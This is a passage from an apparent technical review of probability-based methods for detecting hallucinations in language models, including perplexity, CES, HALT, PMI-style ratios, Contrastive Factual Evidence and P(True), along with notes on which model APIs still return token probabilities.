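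The lowest token probability flags the name, but it can also flag a very unusual word in a true answer, such as "erected" where most writers would put "built". A longer answer is more likely to contain such a word.

### From translation to questions

Scores based on a model's probabilities were in use before chatbots. Researchers introduced perplexity in 1977 to measure how difficult speech recognition tasks were. They later used sequence log-probability to find machine translations that had little to do with the original sentence. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), Guerreiro, Voita and Martins tested detectors on more than 3,400 translations that people had labelled. Among the detectors that needed no reference translation, the translation model's own sequence log-probability worked best.

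Translation is a favourable case for using probability to detect errors, because the original sentence largely determines what the output should mean. A reasonably good model will usually give an invented translation a low probability because it departs from the original. A question such as "Who designed the library?" doesn't contain its answer, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training, and its probabilities reflect any mistakes it learned.

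### The Calibrated Entropy Score

Since an average can hide a single uncertain name, an obvious remedy is to combine it with the most uncertain step. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, do this with their Calibrated Entropy Score (CES). They first collect the token entropies from a set of answers already marked correct. This gives a function *F*₀(*h*), the share of those tokens with an entropy of *h* or less. For a new answer, they look up its mean entropy and its highest entropy and take the geometric mean of the two results:

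$$\text{CES} = \sqrt{F_0(\bar{h}) \cdot F_0(h_{\max})}$$

If the mean is at the 70th percentile of the reference tokens and the maximum is at the 99th, the score is √(0.70 × 0.99), or about 0.83. Higher scores suggest an error. A version that needs no labels builds *F*₀ from all the answers, assuming most are correct.

Villani and colleagues tested CES on eight question sets, ranging from trivia and biomedicine to reading comprehension and arithmetic. They used six open models with up to 13 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. Most combinations of model and question set had 500 answers. GPT-4.1-nano marked the open models' answers correct or incorrect by comparing them with reference answers, and GPT-5.4 did the same for the OpenAI models. In the median combination, 27% of answers were wrong.

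Against the judge's labels, the median AUROC over the 80 combinations was 0.653 for CES, 0.652 for perplexity and 0.562 for the length of the answer alone. At the median, CES and perplexity each scored a correct answer better than a wrong one about two times in three, and CES barely improved on perplexity. Results varied widely across the combinations. With Llama 3 8B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.78 on arithmetic word problems but 0.57 on real questions typed into Google, again with the judge's labels. With Llama 2 7B, perplexity did no better than guessing on the Google questions.

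The formula helps to explain the small gain. *F*₀ never falls as entropy rises, so *F*₀ of the mean ranks answers in essentially the same order as the mean. Any improvement has to come mostly from the maximum, but nearly every long answer has at least one high-entropy token. If the tokens of a correct 30-token answer were independent draws from the reference set, the maximum would be above the 90th percentile 96% of the time. After the square root, the maximum would then multiply the score by between 0.95 and 1, which rarely changes the ranking much.

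Villani and colleagues also found that the entropy distributions of correct and incorrect answers differed in shape in all 80 combinations, even after they removed the difference in means. However, they pooled the tokens from hundreds of answers, and with that many observations a test can detect very small differences. In the median combination, the two cumulative distributions were never more than 10 percentage points apart. A gap of that size can be statistically significant but still of little use for telling whether a single answer is correct.

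The study has two other weaknesses. First, it used the same answers to build the reference distribution and to test the score. This probably made little difference, since the version without labels did equally well. Second, two of the baselines, perplexity and mean entropy, have identical AUROCs to three decimal places on every question set in the detailed results for all six open models and GPT-4o mini. The two formulas use different information, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence, and the software may have calculated both from the same quantity. The figures therefore can't show which score is better.

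### Perplexity on 17 datasets

OpenHalDet covers a wider range of tasks. Li and colleagues compared 16 detectors, including perplexity, on 17 datasets and four open models, with a few further tests on a 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini used reference answers to mark each reply as correct, a hallucination or an abstention, and the researchers left abstentions out of the scoring. A detector therefore couldn't gain by flagging "I don't know", whereas the judge in the CES study had to mark such a reply correct or incorrect.

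The table gives perplexity's AUROC against GPT-4o-mini's labels for five of the datasets, and the average over all 17.

| Model | TriviaQA (trivia) | TruthfulQA | GSM8K (arithmetic) | XSum (summaries) | xLAM (software tool calls) | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
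| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Perplexity did better on trivia than on TruthfulQA with every model, and the gap for Llama 3.1 8B was almost 0.3. This is expected, because TruthfulQA's questions target popular misconceptions, while a wrong answer on trivia is more often a guess, which tends to have a low probability. Summaries were difficult because a document has many acceptable summaries and much of the uncertainty concerns wording.

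Some of the lower figures may be no better than chance. The TruthfulQA result for Llama 3.2 3B is based on 154 answers, and its 95% interval runs from 0.46 to 0.64. Li and colleagues used the test answers to decide whether a high or a low score should count as a sign of error, which keeps every AUROC at 0.5 or above. An AUROC of 0.54 on summaries could therefore come from a score that ranked the wrong summaries slightly ahead of the right ones.

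Size doesn't explain the differences between models either. With Llama 3.3 70B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, lower than with the 8B model, and 0.66 on TruthfulQA, again using GPT-4o-mini's labels. Villani and colleagues also report a lower AUROC on TriviaQA, 0.73 for Llama 3 8B compared with 0.91 here for its close successor, although both figures are based on a judge's labels. The two studies used different prompts and probably had different shares of wrong answers. The share was as low as 4% in some of Villani and colleagues' combinations. A published AUROC for perplexity thus applies only to the model, prompt and questions it was measured with.

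Perplexity still compared well with methods that need more computation. Among detectors that do not use the model's internal activations, it had the best average on Llama 3.1 8B, but not on any of the other three models.

### HALT: probabilities as a time series

Unlike perplexity and CES, which ignore the order of the tokens, HALT uses it. At each step, it records the log-probabilities of 20 tokens: the chosen one and the leading alternatives. It adds five derived quantities, such as the chosen token's rank and the change in uncertainty since the previous step. A small neural network with 5 million parameters processes this series in both directions, focuses on the 15% of steps with the strongest signal, and outputs the probability of an error. Shapiro and colleagues trained it on about 60,000 labelled answers, so HALT needs far more preparation than perplexity.

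In most of their tests, the researchers fed labelled texts from various sources through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the probability it gave each token. These tests therefore show how well one model's probabilities reveal errors in text from elsewhere, rather than in its own answers. The full benchmark covers ten kinds of task. Its labels come from people, including crowd workers, except on the reasoning tasks, where they come from a mixture of fixed rules, GPT-4 and people who settled disagreements.

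The table includes two of the benchmark's human-labelled datasets. FAVA contains answers to questions that require knowledge, and RAGTruth tests whether a text is faithful to a source. The last column gives macro-F1 on the full benchmark. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of relevant cases found. Macro-F1 averages F1 over the true and false classes, so a detector can't do well by calling everything false.

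| Score | FAVA, AUROC | RAGTruth, AUROC | Full benchmark, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.46 | 0.63 | 34.0 |
| Mean entropy of the top 20 tokens | 0.54 | 0.37 | 32.9 |
| HALT | 0.61 | 0.71 | 67.0 |

The gap between 67 and 34 exaggerates HALT's advantage. Giving every text the same verdict would score 32.7, so perplexity, at 34, must have put almost every text on the same side of the cut-off. Shapiro and colleagues set a single cut-off for all ten kinds of task, but typical perplexity can differ greatly between, say, code and conversation. On RAGTruth, perplexity's macro-F1 was 26, even though it ranked the texts moderately well. HALT's lead is smaller in AUROC, which needs no cut-off, at 0.08 on RAGTruth and 0.15 on FAVA.

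Mean entropy ranked the RAGTruth texts in the wrong direction, with an AUROC of 0.37. One likely reason is that entropy measures how spread out Llama's predictions are at each step and does not depend on which token the text contains. This limitation matters more when Llama did not write the text.

HALT seems to use information that averages lose. Conventional classifiers given only summary statistics reached a macro-F1 of at most 43.0, while the networks that read the whole series scored between 55.1 and 67.0. Length does not explain the result, since length alone had an AUROC of 0.56 on the benchmark's mixed labels from people, rules and GPT-4, compared with 0.72 for HALT. But a classifier that Shapiro and colleagues trained on the words of the same answers, without any probabilities, scored 61.9, so much of what separates true from false answers in this benchmark is visible in the text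 itself.

The pattern HALT learns is also largely specific to one model. When the researchers applied the Llama version of HALT to probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell from 67.0 to 54.0, not far above the 50.7 for weighted random guessing. They recommend training a separate detector for each model. In a smaller set of tests on answers that Llama wrote itself, HALT did better than a repeated-sampling method on reading comprehension but worse on summaries.

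### Many good phrasings and confident errors

A low probability may mean only that there are many good ways to phrase an answer. Suppose a model gives 96% of its probability to Canberra as the capital of Australia, split equally among eight wordings, so that each has a probability of 12%. If the model gives a wrong one-word answer to another question a probability of 50%, the wrong answer scores well above any wording of the right one. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length doesn't solve this, because the average still includes the uncertainty about wording.

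Confident errors are harder to detect. A model that has learned a misconception can state it with high probability at every token. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that if true and false answers have the same distribution of entropies, no test based on that distribution can separate them. They also prove that the chance of CES missing an error shrinks exponentially as answers get longer, assuming that token entropies are independent and that false answers have both a higher mean and a higher maximum entropy than true ones. The second assumption fails when the model is confidently wrong, and a longer answer then doesn't help.

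The tests by Kim and colleagues described earlier support the same conclusion, since detectors based on uncertainty gave higher hallucination scores to expressions of doubt than to confident errors. High perplexity can therefore help identify answers to check, but a low value is a poor reason to skip checking. Sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning can reduce the effect of phrasing, but it can't detect a false claim that the model repeats every time.

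### Which models return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of its token probabilities. Commercial services that offer them usually return at most the 20 highest for each token in the output. This leaves out little, since Shapiro and colleagues found that the top 20 held 95% to 99.7% of the total probability across 12 models. The bigger problem is that many leading commercial models return no probabilities, particularly when they reason before answering.

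Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lists token probabilities among the features that reasoning models do not support. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, developers trace the restriction to o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes the error message for much of the GPT-5 series: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

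Some OpenAI models return token probabilities when reasoning is off. According to the forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 returns them if the user sets its reasoning effort to "none", but the list is empty if the user also asks for output in a fixed data format. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 support them on the same condition, according to OpenAI's documentation. GPT-5.2's default setting is "none", according to OpenAI's *gpt 5.2* page, so a developer who raises the reasoning effort to get better answers loses the probabilities.

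Google, by contrast, announced token probabilities for Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer later found that requests for these probabilities had stopped working on the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, with an error stating that the models did not support the feature (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no token probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. According to *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, Gemini 2.5 Flash had also rejected such requests on a different Google service, a day after accepting them.

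The Google evidence comes mostly from individual users, who may have run into temporary faults, and it doesn't show what newer models offer. It does show that users can lose access to probabilities without changing their software. A company that relies on perplexity to flag errors needs to check that every new model and service provides the probabilities required to calculate it.

### What an answer's probability means after hidden reasoning

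Even if a service returned the probabilities of the final answer, hidden reasoning would change their meaning. A reasoning model first writes a working text *r*, which the user may never see, and then the answer *y*. The probability of the answer tokens depends on that particular text. The probability that the model will give the answer at all is an average over every text it might have written:

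$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{r} p(r \mid x) \, p(y \mid x, r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning ends with "so the year is 1912" in 60% of runs and "so the year is 1915" in the other 40%. The model then answers with the year its reasoning named with probability 0.99, and with the other year with probability 0.01. Its overall probability of answering 1912 is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.6. But a user who sees only the final answer and its probability will see 0.99 in almost every run, whether the answer is 1912 or 1915. That probability measures how predictable the answer is after the hidden reasoning, so it leaves out the uncertainty about which year the reasoning would name.

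Including the reasoning tokens in the score would not restore a useful measure of the answer. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning and five of answer, the answer makes up about 0.5% of the average, so perplexity mostly measures how predictable the reasoning is. Turning reasoning off gives an ordinary answer probability, but the model then reaches its answer in a different way, and the answer itself may differ. To estimate the 60% in the example, a user would have to ask the question many times and count how often the model gives each year.

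## Separating truth from wording, length and familiarity

Asking a model the same question many times takes a lot of compute, so researchers have also tried to correct the likelihood of a single answer. Their corrections score the same words twice, usually in two different contexts, and compare the results. Anything that changes both scores equally, such as a rare name, cancels out. The remaining difference may reflect truth or some other property of the text that affects the two scores differently.

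### Four influences besides truth

A model has to divide a fixed amount of probability among all the ways of expressing one answer, such as the eight wordings of the Canberra answer in the previous section. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gave this effect its name. One of the paper's examples asks for the most populous nation in North America. When the options are "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 gives "USA" the higher probability. When "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", which means the same thing, GPT-3 gives "Canada" the higher probability.

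A correct answer can be more likely than any single false one simply because the false ones share their probability, as with the wrong years in the FACTOR example. This can make truth look easier to detect than it is. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution was more likely than a single wrong one in 87.4% of comparisons, but it had only 59.0% of the probability when Krestnikov added up all the possible wrong forms.

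The same study shows the effect of length in a condition where the errors followed a single consistent rule. The wrong solutions were on average 0.58 tokens shorter than the correct ones, and each token was a single character. A model that copied the training frequencies would have given the correct solutions 50% of the probability, but the models gave them between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. When the two solutions were equally long, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%, so the difference in length explains much of the shortfall.

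Word frequency matters even when two sentences have the same length. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) gives the example of France and Tuvalu: a sentence that mentions France will probably have a higher length-normalised likelihood than an equally long one that mentions Tuvalu, because France appears more often in the training text. The paper uses a correction called SLOR, which subtracts the log-probability the words would have if each were drawn separately according to its overall frequency:

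$$\text{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log p(S) - \log p_u(S)}{|S|}$$

Here *p*ᵤ is the product of the individual word frequencies, and |*S*| is the sentence length. If "Tuvalu" lowers both terms by 4 more than "France" does, the difference cancels out. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes SLOR as the most successful of several scores for predicting how natural people find a sentence. SLOR was not designed to detect falsehood, and the correction raises the score of a false sentence about Tuvalu as much as it raises the score of a true one.

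Repetition is the hardest of the four influences to remove, because a frequently repeated claim may be true or false. When Krestnikov raised the share of solutions that followed the false rule to 60%, the models gave the false solution a higher likelihood in 72% of pairs. When the share was 80%, they did so in 90% of pairs.

Something similar happens in models trained on ordinary text. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song or where a basketball player was born. A model might wrongly name a director more famous than the real one. When a model gave a wrong answer about a film or song, its confidence, measured as average token probability, tended to be higher if more Wikipedia articles mentioned both the answer and the film or song. The rank correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.66 after adjusting for how well known each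 of the two was. The link disappeared for players' birthplaces, perhaps because few articles mention both the player and the city.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that true and false statements about cities, medical treatments and word meanings generally received the highest probabilities, while synthetic statements received the lowest. The probabilities therefore reflected the subject's familiarity more clearly than the statement's truth. Familiarity may also affect a model's explicit verdicts. In *On Fact and Frequency* (2025), van de Sande, Acar and colleagues reworded false climate claims to sound uncertain and asked three models to check them. The models were slightly less likely to call a claim false if they also estimated that people often make it. That link is hard to interpret because adding "it is believed that"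 to a false claim can make it true.

Linguists face the same problem when they use likelihood to study grammar. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) note that GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the correct "The moons emerge", because people seldom write about more than one moon. They argue that probabilities are informative about grammar when two sentences convey nearly the same message. In their tests on 280,000 sentence pairs, probability was poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences that were not matched in this way. FACTOR applies the same principle to truth, but it needs false versions of every sentence. The corrections below leave the sentence unchanged and alter the text before it.

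### Dividing by the probability without the question

Holtzman and colleagues divide an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{question})}{p(y \mid \text{neutral text})}$$

The logarithm of this ratio is a form of pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of how strongly two things are associated. One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". Suppose a model gives "whirlpool bath" a probability of 0.00001 after the neutral text and 0.001 after the question, and gives "puddle" 0.0004 and 0.004. "Puddle" is the likelier answer after the question, but the question makes it only 10 times as likely, compared with 100 times for "whirlpool bath", so the correct answer has the higher ratio.

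Dividing an answer's probability given the question by its probability without the question ranks answers, by Bayes' rule, by how probable they make the question, so competing phrasings do less harm. Holtzman and colleagues asked GPT-3 why a bar had closed. The answer "it was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16, and "it was 3:30AM" about −20, although both are good answers. When they put the answer first and scored the statement that the bar had closed, its log-probability was about −12 after either time.

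"Surface Form Competition" tested a ratio, the probability of an answer given the question divided by its probability without the question, on eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models and 16 sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on the model, the ratio had the best or joint best accuracy on 62.5% to 87% of the sets. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, rose from 33.2% with plain likelihood to 58.0% with the ratio. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.5%, while length-normalised likelihood reached 77.2%. GPT-2 generated HellaSwag's wrong continuations, which are often strange even without the passage, and dividing by their probability without the passage removes that clue.

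The evidence that competing phrasings caused the original errors is weaker than the accuracy gains suggest. Holtzman and colleagues reversed the order of cause and effect in one set of questions, so that the model always scored the same sentence and no phrasings could compete. If competition had been lowering the accuracy of plain likelihood, this change should have raised it. Accuracy rose for four of the eight models, stayed the same for one and fell for three, including the two largest. The reversed sentences were a little less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

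Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competition between phrasings can change which option a model chooses. Suppose a model gives two options probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, leaving 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to other phrasings of the second option, its total would be only 0.45, still below the first. With instruction-tuned models that saw the options and two worked examples, competition could have changed at most 5% of the choices. In models that benefited from seeing the options, using the ratio generally reduced accuracy.

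They also pointed out that dividing an answer's score by its general probability penalizes answers that fit many questions, such as "water", even when they are right, because these answers have a high probability without any particular question.

### The "surprisingly likely" score on TruthfulQA

A method for rewarding honest answers from crowds led to almost the same formula. If people are paid more for agreeing with each other, they earn the most by giving the most common answer, so some schemes instead reward answers that are more common than expected. *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) applied this idea to language models by dividing an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a question mark alone.

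Goel gives the example of a question about which Dutch city is the seat of government. Amsterdam is the more likely guess for almost any question about a Dutch city, so a model could assign it a higher probability than the correct answer, The Hague. Dividing each answer's probability by its general probability reduces Amsterdam's advantage.

Goel found large gains from the ratio on TruthfulQA, although it is less obvious why the ratio should help with misconceptions. The claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck is rare in general but common after a question about broken mirrors, so it should also get a high ratio. The table gives the share of questions where each method chose a true reference answer, for four of the study's seven base models.

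| Model | Likelihood | Length-normalised likelihood | Surprisingly likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 36% | 36% | 52% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 34% | 54% | 58% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 43% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2 70B (compressed) | 37% | 51% | 58% |

The ratio's largest gain over plain likelihood was 24 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 7B, where it corrected 313 wrong choices and made 120 right ones wrong. But most of this gain came from fixing plain likelihood's preference for short answers, since dividing by length alone raised the score by 20 points. Compared with length-normalised likelihood, the ratio gained only 4 to 7 points on the three LLaMA-2 models. The scores are also low in absolute terms. Questions have 7.6 answers on average, about 3.5 of them true, so random guessing would be right roughly 46% of the time.

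Part of the remaining gain may come from how the test's answers are written. Goel also tried shortlisting the most likely answers and choosing the one with the lowest probability when the question is left out. This method did better on TruthfulQA as the shortlist grew, even though the question barely affects the choice when the shortlist is long. Unusual answers are therefore more likely to be true on this test, whatever the question. Goel also ran the ratio on two tests of everyday reasoning, where it beat or nearly matched plain likelihood with every model. This suggests that the ratio doesn't work only on TruthfulQA, although those two tests don't measure resistance to misconceptions.

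The results varied greatly by category. With LLaMA-2 7B, the ratio did better than plain likelihood in 28 categories, worse in seven and equally well in three.

| Category | 7B, likelihood | 7B, ratio | 13B, likelihood | 13B, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion: People | 4% | 74% | 9% | 65% |
| Misconceptions | 33% | 73% | 29% | 70% |
| Logical Falsehood | 86% | 29% | 86% | 29% |
| Politics | 60% | 10% | 80% | 40% |
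| Misinformation | 75% | 8% | 100% | 17% |
| Indexical Error: Time | 44% | 6% | 88% | 19% |

Many categories hold only a few questions, but some of the losses are too large to dismiss. In several of the failing categories, including Misinformation and the questions about time, the true reference answer is often "I have no comment". A question does little to make this stock reply more likely, so its ratio is low. Logical Falsehood contains questions such as whether all real numbers are real numbers. The right answer is the obvious one, which is a disadvantage under a score that favours surprising answers. Goel suggests requiring a minimum likelihood before the ratio counts, but does not test this.

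### Contrastive Factual Evidence

*Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares a claim's likelihood after two prompts that mention truth directly, instead of comparing its likelihood with and without a question. The prompts are "The following statement is factually true:" and "The following statement is factually false:". The difference between the two log-likelihoods is the Contrastive Factual Evidence (CFE).

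Bayes' rule explains why this difference should say something about truth. Let *y* be the claim. The probability that it is true is

$$P(\text{true} \mid y) = \frac{p(y \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true})}{p(y \mid \text{true})\,P(\text{true}) + p(y \mid \text{false})\,P(\text{false})}$$

Here *p*(*y* | true) is the chance of drawing this claim from all true claims, and *P*(true) is the share of claims that are true. Dividing the top and bottom by the top gives

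$$P(\text{true} \mid y) = \sigma\left(\log \frac{p(y \mid \text{true})}{p(y \mid \text{false})} + \log \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The two distributions of claims are unknown, so Srey and colleagues substitute the model's likelihoods after the two prefixes. If half of all claims are true, the second term is zero and only the CFE remains.

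Suppose a 20-token claim has a log-likelihood of −38 after the "true" prefix and −40 after the "false" one. The difference is 2, which gives a probability of σ(2) = 0.88. Srey and colleagues first divide the difference by the number of tokens, which gives 0.1 per token and a probability of 0.525. They call this an approximation because Bayes' rule requires the total difference. They also average the score over five pairs of prefixes with different wording.

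If the claim mentions Tuvalu, the rare name might lower both log-likelihoods by 5, to −43 and −45, but the difference is still 2. In general, write each of the model's log-likelihoods as the ideal value plus an error, ε₁ after "true" and ε₀ after "false". The CFE then contains only ε₁ − ε₀, and any part that the two errors share disappears. Srey and colleagues prove that, if the errors have the same mean and the same standard deviation *s*, and the share of true claims is known,

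$$\text{calibration error} \le \frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}} \sqrt{1 - \rho}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the errors, and the calibration error is a root-mean-square version of the one defined earlier. With *s* = 1, the limit is 0.35 if the errors are unrelated and 0.11 if their correlation is 0.9. They expect a high correlation because the same model scores the same words both times, but they leave its actual size as an empirical question. The bound also applies to the total difference, whereas most of their tests use the length-normalised one.

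Errors that affect only one prefix do not cancel. If a model's training data often presented a myth as fact, the model may give the myth a higher probability after the "true" prefix, so the contrast would support the myth. The method also assumes that the two prefixes make a model favour different claims. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) provides some support for this. It found that models gave the correct end of a sentence a lower probability after two false sentences than after true ones. But labels may have less influence during training. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that training a model on documents clearly marked as false still led it to treat their claims as true, except when the claims were egregious.

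### Results in eight languages

Srey and colleagues tested CFE on 48,680 short statements, the same 6,085 in each of eight languages. The statements cover animals, chemical elements, cities, companies, inventions and scientific facts, and each is labelled true or false. They used 12 models from the Qwen-3, Qwen-3.5 and Gemma-4 families, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version.

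The table gives the average AUROC against the dataset's labels. Normalised P(True) is the probability a model gives to "True" when asked about the statement, divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

| Score | English | Spanish | German | Thai | Hindi | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFE | 0.778 | 0.731 | 0.708 | 0.601 | 0.581 | 0.689 |
| Normalised P(True) | 0.744 | 0.720 | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.640 | 0.694 |
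| Perplexity | 0.724 | 0.673 | 0.660 | 0.584 | 0.560 | 0.644 |

CFE beat perplexity in every language, by 0.054 in English and 0.045 on average. Overall, CFE and normalised P(True) differed by less than the standard errors, which were about 0.014. All three scores were weak in Hindi and Thai, which suggests that the models' likelihoods carry less information about truth in those languages.

Most of the benefit comes from contrasting the "true" and "false" prefixes. The difference between the likelihoods after the two prefixes had an average AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.631 for the likelihood after the "true" prefix alone. The likelihood after the "false" prefix had an AUROC of 0.603, so the models tended to find true statements likelier than false ones even when the prefix labelled them false. Using one pair of prefixes instead of five reduced the AUROC of the difference to 0.673, and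 length normalisation barely changed it.

The near tie with normalised P(True) hides large differences between ways of running the models. The overall figures average three set-ups:

| Set-up | CFE | Normalised P(True) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 0.736 | 0.782 |
| Instruction-tuned model, plain text | 0.678 | 0.751 |
| Instruction-tuned model, chat format | 0.652 | 0.550 |

Normalised P(True) was better with plain text, but close to guessing when instruction-tuned models received the statement in the chat format that most users rely on. CFE's performance dropped less in the chat format. At least on these statements, someone with access to a base model would have done better to ask it directly whether a statement was true.

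### Calibration close to 50%

Srey and colleagues also report that CFE, once converted to a probability, had the lowest average calibration error of the ten methods they compared, at 0.115. Always answering 0.5 would have produced a lower error, since about half the statements are true.

The Brier score is better at detecting such uninformative answers. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25. CFE's average of 0.2405 was the best in the comparison, but only slightly better than always answering 0.5. It scored 0.231 in English and 0.248 in Hindi. In Hindi and Thai, where CFE's calibration error was lowest, at about 0.06, it could barely separate true statements from false ones.

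Length normalisation probably explains part of this. It turned the 0.88 in the example above into 0.525, and it also pushes other probabilities towards 0.5. In English, where CFE ranked statements best, its calibration error was 0.158, the highest of the eight languages. Scores that rank statements well but stay near 0.5 understate how well they separate true statements from false ones. The comparison with perplexity is weak evidence about calibration, because perplexity is not a probability of truth. The researchers had to rescale its values to run from 0 to 1, and a few extreme values can then push almost all the others to one end.

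CFE's probabilities also depend on knowing what share of claims are true. When Srey and colleagues varied the share of false statements from 10% to 90% but kept assuming that half were false, the calibration error rose to as much as 0.4. Supplying the correct share reduced the error to as little as 0.04, but the share then largely determines the probabilities. For example, if only 10% of claims are true, evidence of 0.1 per token raises the probability from 0.100 to 0.109. A user can still rank claims by CFE without knowing the share, because the share shifts every score equally.

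### Transfer to Hindi and the human check

Srey and colleagues then tried to improve the weak Hindi scores. They trained Qwen-3.5-4B to give each Hindi statement the same CFE as its English translation, without Hindi truth labels. On statements held back from training, the AUROC rose from 0.570 to 0.705, compared with 0.879 in English. In short biographies that the model wrote in Hindi, the share of claims that a judge model marked correct rose from 27.5% to 32.9%. Training the model to match both English likelihoods, instead of only their difference, gave nearly the same share, 32.4%, but the biographies contained fewer claims.

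The study's only human ratings come from a check on that judge. Two of the researchers labelled 251 claims from the biographies, using machine translations for German and Hindi. On the English claims, they agreed with each other 88% of the time (a kappa of 0.73), while the judge agreed with the human labels 76% of the time (0.53). The judge's agreement with the human labels was higher in German and Hindi, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.63. These figures are a reason for caution about the gain in the biographies, but they don't measure how well CFE itself agrees with people. Measuring that would require calculating CFE on answers that people had rated, including long answers and popular misconceptions, which the 48,680 short statements were not designed to test.

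## Asking the model for the probability that an answer is true

The corrections in the previous section are meant to remove the effect of wording from an answer's likelihood. Another way to avoid much of that effect is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is true. P(True) is the probability the model then gives to the word "True". If a correct answer has eight good wordings, each has a low likelihood, but the model can give all eight a high P(True).

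### From an answer to P(True)

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. The model first answers a question, such as who was the first president of the United States. A program then puts the question and the proposed answer into a new prompt, followed by a question about whether that answer is (A) True or (B) False, and records the probability the model assigns to "A" as the next token. The check takes little more compute than reading the prompt, because the model doesn't write anything at this step.

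Other versions ask for the word itself, and the model may then give much of its probability to other openings. The normalised version from the previous section removes them:

$$P_{\text{norm}}(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{True})}{p(\text{True}) + p(\text{False})}$$

Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.30, "False" 0.10 and other openings, such as "The", 0.60. The plain score is 0.30, which suggests doubt, but the normalised score is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Probabilities of 0.003 and 0.001 would also give 0.75, although the model would then almost never reply with either word.

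Researchers also differ on which tokens to count. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of variants of "True" and "False" that differ in capitalization or a leading space, while *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) also accepts words such as "yes" and "correct". Two papers that report P(True) may therefore have measured slightly different quantities.

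Another version first shows the model several of its own samples. In an example from Kadavath and colleagues, the question is who the third US president was, and the prompt lists five "brainstormed ideas": Thomas Jefferson twice, and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. The model then judges whether one of them, Monroe, is correct. The list lets the model compare that answer with alternatives and shows which answer it produces most often.

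P(True) and likelihood can disagree sharply. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (*Inside-Out*, 2025) asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The vehicle is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

| Answer | Correct? | Likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 |
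| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 |

The model would almost never write "Volvo Buses", but when asked whether that answer is true, it gives it a higher P(True) than "BMW". It also gives "BMW Group" a P(True) of 0.980, although "BMW Group" and "Volvo Buses" can't both be right. The model judges each answer separately, so the scores of competing answers need not add up to 1.

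### Calibration in the original study

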